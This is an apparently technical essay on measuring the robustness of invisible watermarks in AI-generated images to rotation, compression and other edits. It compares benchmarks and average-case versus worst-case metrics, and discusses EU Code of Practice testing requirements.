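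Several measures in the quality scale compare the altered image with the original pixel by pixel, and a rotation moves nearly every pixel even though the picture still looks fine. Abud and colleagues observe that such measures overstate the damage from geometric changes. People would probably rate a rotated image above its score in *WAVES*, which makes StegaStamp's early failure under rotation look even worse. The scale also depends on which other altered images were in the pool, so a loss of 0.42 in this benchmark can't be compared with a figure from another one.

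An and colleagues also use quality to limit the range. When they summarise a watermark's robustness, they average only over strengths with a quality loss below 0.8. This serves the same purpose as the human raters in the SynthID-Image evaluation, since a watermark doesn't need to be detectable in an image too damaged to use. Blur is Stable Signature's worst distortion, and the five levels of blur have an average quality loss of about 1.2, so the limit must exclude some of them. A looser or stricter limit could change how robust Stable Signature appears.

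Combined distortions in *WAVES* are not always harder than single ones. Stable Signature's average TPR is 93.7% after a combination of geometric changes but 59.4% after rotation alone, presumably because the combinations use smaller angles. Blur, noise and compression together reduce its average TPR to 30.0%, which is lower than for noise alone (87.0%) or compression alone (79.3%) but higher than for blur alone (0%).

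The thresholds in *WAVES* are less precise than they look. Each collection has 5,000 unmarked reference images, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to five false alarms. With so few, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.23%.

### WARP: fixed settings and a few sweeps

*WARP* covers far more watermarks (32) and uses a stricter FPR of 0.01%. Of its 34 image alterations, 13 are everyday distortions and the rest are methods for removing watermarks or rebuilding images. Its overall averages combine both kinds, so they don't measure how well watermarks survive everyday editing alone.

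All the settings that Abud and colleagues name for their main results are fixed, such as rotations of 30° and 90° and JPEG quality 50, but they give no strength for most of the single distortions. Two distortions imitate chains of events with fixed steps. One adds noise, applies a popular photo filter and compresses the image at quality 50. The other imitates a photograph of a screen by shrinking the image to 0.7 of its size, compressing it at quality 60, tilting it slightly, adding noise and compressing it again at quality 50. Such a chain is easier to relate to real use than an average over random combinations, but it covers only one series of changes that an image might go through.

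Many of the newer watermarks survive moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops. Rotation by 30° is the most damaging everyday geometric change and defeats many watermarks that survive everything else. The watermarks that resist it best, including DWSF and DFT Circle, have a built-in way to relocate the mark after rotation. Rotation by 90° is also among the most damaging everyday distortions, so a test at that angle alone would have revealed the weakness to rotation but understated it.

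StegaStamp is the most robust watermark for finished images in *WARP* and the most robust of the three in *WAVES*, but in the SynthID-Image evaluation it ranks sixth of eight at random strengths and fifth at extreme ones. Most of this difference comes from the choice of tests. *WARP* and *WAVES* base a large share of their overall results on deliberate removal, which StegaStamp resists well, while more than a quarter of the transformations in the SynthID-Image evaluation are spatial. On everyday distortions, *WAVES* and the SynthID-Image evaluation give very similar results. In both, StegaStamp is nearly perfect under noise and colour changes but weak under rotation and cropping.

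Abud and colleagues also ran sweeps for JPEG compression, noise and blur, and the curves have quite different shapes. InvisMark's bit errors rise steeply even under light compression. Most watermarks get worse gradually as noise increases. DCT CAISS, an older method that spreads its message over many wave patterns, reads almost every bit correctly until the blur reaches a critical width, where it suddenly fails.

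The choice of test matters especially when failure is this sudden. A fixed-strength test would give almost complete success below the critical width and failure above it, while a random-strength test would give a figure in between. When the curve is gradual, as it is for noise, the result at a medium strength would be much closer to the average over the range.

Even a fixed strength can damage a watermark more in small images than in large ones. At JPEG quality 50, the average bit error rate of 24 watermarks was 20% on images of 299 × 299 pixels and 7% on images of 2040 × 1300. Most decoders shrink a large image to a fixed size before reading it, which averages out much of the error that compression adds to individual pixels. Small images don't get this benefit, and some decoders have to enlarge them. A developer who tests only large photographs could overestimate how well a watermark survives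 in thumbnails at the same JPEG quality. Abud and colleagues recommend reporting the resolution along with the score, particularly for watermarks with long messages, whose results vary most with image size.

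## Which test supports which robustness claim

"Robust to rotation" can mean at least four things, and each requires a different measurement.

| Claim | Quantity needed | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| It works at this setting | Failure rate at that strength, p(θ) | A good average over a range |
| It usually works in ordinary use | Average failure rate over the strengths people apply, R | A good result at one severe strength |
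| It works at every setting in this range | Per-image worst case, W | A good average, or a sweep with few failures at each strength |
| It works against someone who chooses the setting | Worst single strength (P), worst-of-k (Wₖ) or W, depending on what that person can see and how often they can try | A good average |

### Where the inferences fail

If a website saves every upload at JPEG quality 60, its owner needs the failure rate at 60. An average over a range gives only a loose upper limit on that rate. When a test draws m strengths equally often, each has weight 1/m in the average failure rate R, so the failure rate p(θ) at any one strength θ is at most m × R. With five qualities, including 60, and an average failure rate of 2%, up to 10% of marks could be lost at quality 60. If the test drew from a continuous range, the average gives no limit, because a single strength has zero weight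 in it.

A result at one severe strength can mislead about ordinary use, because the system may pass there and fail at milder strengths, or fail only at strengths that nobody applies. Even random draws from the right distribution can mislead if people choose the strength to suit the picture. In the earlier example of two photographs, doubling the brightness destroyed the mark in the snow scene, and darkening destroyed it in the night scene. A test that picks one of these two factors at random for each image has an expected failure rate of 50%. But people tend to brighten dark pictures and darken bright ones, and both marks survive those edits. A tester with records of real edits can avoid this problem by keeping each strength paired with the image it was applied to.

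A claim about every strength in the range requires W, the share of images that fail somewhere in that range. W also limits the failure rate in ordinary use. If W is 1% and each image goes through one transformation within the range, at most 1% of images fail, whatever the distribution of strengths and however people match strengths to images. P gives the same guarantee only if people choose the strength without regard to the image. A low R does not guarantee a low W. If every image fails only in one narrow window of strengths, W is 100% but R can be close to zero.

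The damage someone can do by choosing the setting depends on their access to the detector. Without access, and with one setting for all images, they can defeat at most a share P of the marks. With access and k random tries per image, they can expect to defeat a share Wₖ, which approaches W as k grows. If a mark fails at 2% of strengths, for example, 50 random tries defeat it with a probability of 64%. Such access will be common in Europe, because providers who sign the European Commission's Code of Practice must offer a public detector wherever the public may see their system's output. The Code encourages limits on the rate of requests, which slow the search but don't change W. Someone who wants to remove a mark can also use methods other than rotation and cropping, so even a W of zero for those transformations is no evidence that the watermark resists deliberate removal.

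### The case for the average

Gowal and colleagues separate robustness to everyday changes from security against people who try to remove or forge a mark. They measure everyday robustness with random transformations of reasonable strength, and treat worst-case robustness as part of security. This makes sense if ordinary users don't search for failures. People who crop a picture to fit a frame don't know whether a detector will still recognise it. The number of failures they cause depends on how often they happen to use a strength that makes the detector fail, so the existence of one such strength matters little.

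The argument holds only if ordinary use does not favour the copies in which the detector misses the mark. Even without an attacker, a platform could break this condition by labelling or demoting copies in which it detects a mark, because the copies it misses may then spread further. The share of misses among the images people see would then be higher than R.

The right figure also depends on what counts as one failure. If every picture circulates in k independently altered copies, R is still the expected share of undetected copies, which is the figure a platform needs if it counts missing labels. Wₖ is the share of pictures with at least one undetected copy, which a newsroom needs if it worries about a single unlabelled copy fooling its readers. For an R of 0.02% and 50 copies, Wₖ can be as high as 1%, or about fifty times R.

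Finally, many users apply the same transformation strength every time. A website recompresses every image at the same quality, and a badly mounted camera tilts every photograph by the same angle. If the detector always fails at that setting, a good average across strengths doesn't help these users. The watermark's developer can fairly quote the average, as long as such users can also look up the result for their own setting.

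### The case for the worst case

Engstrom and colleagues found that a few random tries are usually enough to fool a classifier. They conclude that such models may be unreliable "even in benign settings", where there is no attacker, because objects in real photographs aren't always upright and centred. Ten tries fooled the classifier on 80% of CIFAR-10 images but only 27% of MNIST images, so "usually" fits the CIFAR-10 result better.

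These results do show that the classifiers were unreliable, but an average would have shown it too. An image that fails on one draw with probability r fails at least once in k draws with probability at most k × r, so

Wₖ ≤ k × R.

If ten random draws break 80% of images, a single draw must break at least 8%, and on CIFAR-10 it broke 39%. So failures that turn up within a few random tries also show up in a random-strength test. This argument is not a reason for ordinary users to worry about failures that only a search over hundreds of settings can find.

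Uncertainty about how people will use a system is a stronger reason to care about worst cases. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) points out that users with a good worst-case guarantee don't have to work out which inputs matter for their application, so such guarantees suit general-purpose tools. A watermark on billions of images is such a tool, and its developer can't know every website and photo editor the images will pass through. However, this argument only helps when the worst case is good. A developer who measures a W of 70% still has to find out which strengths people use, because a watermark with that figure could be useless or could hardly ever fail in practice.

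### Small failure rates on billions of images

A difference that looks negligible as a percentage can amount to many images. The table applies the failure rates that Gowal and colleagues measured for SynthID-O to ten billion images, each transformed once. (Google has watermarked more images and video frames than that.) The last row instead shows how many images have at least one extreme setting that would defeat the mark, using the limits derived earlier from their results.

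| | Failure rate | Out of ten billion images |
|---|---|---|
| Random strengths | 0.02% | 2 million |
| Extreme strengths | 0.28% | 28 million |
| At least one of the 29 extreme settings | about 2% to 8% | about 200 to 800 million |

This is an illustration, not an estimate for any deployed system. SynthID-O isn't the version that marks Google's own images, and nobody has shown that the test's mixture of transformations resembles real use, where many images are never altered and others go through several changes in a row.

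At the test's FPR of 0.1%, ten billion unmarked images would also produce ten million false alarms, five times the number of misses at random strengths. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to check a large part of what people share on the web, and most of it may carry no mark. A real service would therefore probably use a stricter threshold and miss more marks than the table reports.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

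Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, suggest that what people want from a robustness measure probably lies somewhere between the two extremes. They propose a measure that gives more weight to the strengths with the highest loss:

(E[loss(x, θ)^q])^(1/q),

where E is the average over random strengths θ for one image x. The result is then averaged over images. With q = 1, this is the ordinary average loss, and as q grows, it approaches the highest loss in the range. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at 90% of strengths and 3 at the other 10%. The measure is then 0.39 for q = 1, 2.4 for q = 10 and 2.9 for q = 100.

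Rice and colleagues tested a standard network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with random flips, rotations of up to 10°, scaling by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and crops of up to 4 pixels. The measure was 0.44 for q = 1, 2.45 for q = 10 and 4.64 for q = 100, and the highest losses they found averaged 5.63. If the loss is the usual negative logarithm, 0.44 corresponds to a probability of 64% for the correct label, and 5.63 to less than 0.5%.

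The result is hard to estimate for large q, because plain random draws rarely hit the few strengths that dominate it. With 500 plain draws, the estimate for q = 100 was only 3.69. Rice and colleagues got 4.64 by drawing each strength with a probability proportional to its loss raised to a power t, and taking the geometric mean of all the losses. They raised t from 0 to q, so the draws were ordinary random ones at first and then increasingly favoured strengths with a high loss. Two reports that use the same q can therefore differ just because one used a more thorough search.

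Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that q has no clear meaning for users. Their own measure ignores a stated share ρ of the possible changes. An image counts as a success if the classifier is right on at least 1 − ρ of them:

ProbAcc(ρ) = share of images with r(x) ≤ ρ,

where r(x) is the chance of failure on one random draw. With ρ = 1%, a score of 79% means that for 79% of images, at least 99% of the possible changes leave the label correct. Robey and colleagues measured this for random noise that changes each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels. They compared a standard network with one trained against deliberately chosen noise and one trained with their own method.

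| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Untouched | Random noise | ProbAcc, ρ = 1% | Deliberately chosen noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Training against chosen noise (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Their method does best when the measure ignores 1% of noise patterns, and worst when someone chooses the pattern. Training against chosen noise raises accuracy in the last column by 46 points but lowers accuracy on untouched images by 10 points. Someone who never faces an attacker would lose those 10 points and gain nothing. The trade-off looks milder for rotations and shifts, since worst-of-10 training lowered accuracy on untouched images by about one point at most in tests by Engstrom and colleagues.

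Geometry is another reason the results for noise don't carry over to rotation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so typically about 2% of the length of a random noise pattern points in any one harmful direction, while an attacker can aim all of it there. In a simplified problem with two classes, Robey and colleagues prove that the penalty for tolerating all but a share ρ of changes shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, while the penalty for tolerating every change does not. Rotation has only one dimension, so a harmful angle is much easier to hit by chance.

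Robey and colleagues train with a related quantity, the average loss over the fraction ρ of changes with the highest loss, known in finance as conditional value at risk. When each result is either a pass or a failure, all these measures depend only on r. The table shows how much one image adds to each measure before averaging over images.

| Measure | r = 0.1% | r = 1% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
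| Random-strength failure rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Worst-of-10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Average over the worst 5% of strengths | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Rice and colleagues, q = 10 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Robey and colleagues, ρ = 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Per-image worst case | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One intermediate measure counts an image that fails once in a thousand draws as half a failure, while another does not count it as a failure at all. Which measure is right depends on how bad a rare failure is, so no experiment can settle it. ProbAcc is the easiest intermediate measure to turn into a claim readers can understand, such as "for 95% of images, at least 99% of angles work".

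ProbAcc has two weaknesses. First, estimating it for a small ρ takes many draws per image. With 100 draws, the number Robey and colleagues use for their accuracy on random noise, an image with a true failure rate of 2% has a 40% chance of showing at most one failure and so passing at ρ = 1%. Second, ProbAcc examines each image separately, so it doesn't show whether different images fail at the same strength. If every image fails at the same 1% of angles, ProbAcc is 100% at ρ = 1%, even though the model misclassifies every image when the camera tilts by one of those angles.

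*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the probabilistic approach. The SynthID-Image evaluation (2025) reports results only for random and extreme transformation strengths.

### What the EU rules require

Neither Article 50(2) of the AI Act nor the final Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, specifies how strong the transformations in a provider's test should be.

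| | Article 50(2) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Transformations | None named | Compression, noise, filtering, mirroring, cropping, rotation, scaling, print-and-scan and others |
| Strengths | None | None |
| Distribution | None | Conditions "representative of real-world use" |
| Pass mark | None | None |

The European Commission's Code states that typical processing can distort an image to varying degrees, depending on the settings. This suggests testing a range of strengths rather than one, but the Code doesn't specify which range. Signatories must also maintain "intended performance levels" and show low error rates, but the Code gives no figure for either.

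The requirement to test under realistic conditions suggests averaging over ordinary use. The Code covers deliberate attacks separately and lets signatories choose which threats are plausible for their system, so its division resembles the one Gowal and colleagues draw. But it also requires marks to be robust to typical processing, and a watermark that always fails at one common JPEG quality would hardly meet that requirement, even if its average were good.

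The Code's glossary links the error rate to the chance of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated. Read literally, that covers false alarms but not missed marks. However, signatories must test on their own marked content, which would make little sense if misses didn't count. The Code also asks for test data that the developers didn't use in training, as far as possible, but has no such rule for transformation strengths. A provider could therefore train a watermark at JPEG quality 50 and test it on new images at the same quality.

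Under the Code, a system's marking techniques are also judged together. For images that people can share online, these currently include signed metadata and an invisible watermark. If a crop destroys the watermark in 10% of images and the editing software independently strips the metadata from half of them, only 5% lose both. That is a fair measure of the whole system, but a poor guide to results on a website that strips all metadata, where only the watermark can remain. A test report therefore has to specify whether the images still had their metadata.

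No recognised standard fills these gaps yet. The Code tells signatories to use internal benchmarks and industry best practices until recognised evaluation methods and benchmarks emerge, particularly ones endorsed by the Commission's AI Office.

Outsiders can do some of the checking. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can ask signatories for access to both the marking and detection systems, and could then run their own sweep. Independent researchers can use the detector for free with no limit on requests, so they could also run a sweep on images they generate through the provider's service.

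The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Signing the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. The Office could use a review to add transformation strengths or a common test.

### What a test report has to state

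Readers can check a robustness claim only if they know how the tester chose the strengths and counted the failures. The table gives an example for a watermark under rotation.

| What to state | Example | What readers can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | −30° to 30° | Tell whether the result covers a 40° turn |
| Distribution and scale | Uniform, in degrees | Judge how closely the test resembles their own use |
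| Draws per image | 20 | Interpret "failed at least once" |
| Random seeds | Published with the code | Repeat the test exactly |
| Threshold | One for all angles, with the FPR measured on unmarked images, both upright and rotated | Compare the TPR with that of another detector |
| Results by strength | Failure rate in each band of 5° | Find a narrow weakness or reweight the result |
| Meaning of "worst" | Share of images that failed at least once in 20 draws | Distinguish it from the failure rate at 30° |

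For rotation, the report also has to name the interpolation method and say what happens to the empty corners.

Results by strength are more useful if they come in two forms. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, notes that many benchmarks score a classifier at one arbitrary level of distortion. That score is a single point on a curve that shows, for every level, the share of images an attack has fooled at or below it. A tester can draw the same kind of curve for rotation by counting, at each angle, the images that fail at that angle or a smaller one. For the four images in the earlier example, the two curves are:

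| | 5° | 25° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail at this angle | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Fail at this angle or a smaller one | 25% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the lower row, readers can look up the per-image worst case, over the tested angles, for whatever range matters to them.

Publishing the raw results would let readers compute the worst single strength, the expected worst-of-k result, the per-image worst case over the tested strengths, and the average for any distribution over those strengths. A test of 5,000 images at 61 angles, one for each degree from −30° to 30°, produces 305,000 passes and failures, which fit into a file of about 38 kilobytes. If the file held detection scores instead, along with the scores of unmarked images, readers could also change the threshold.
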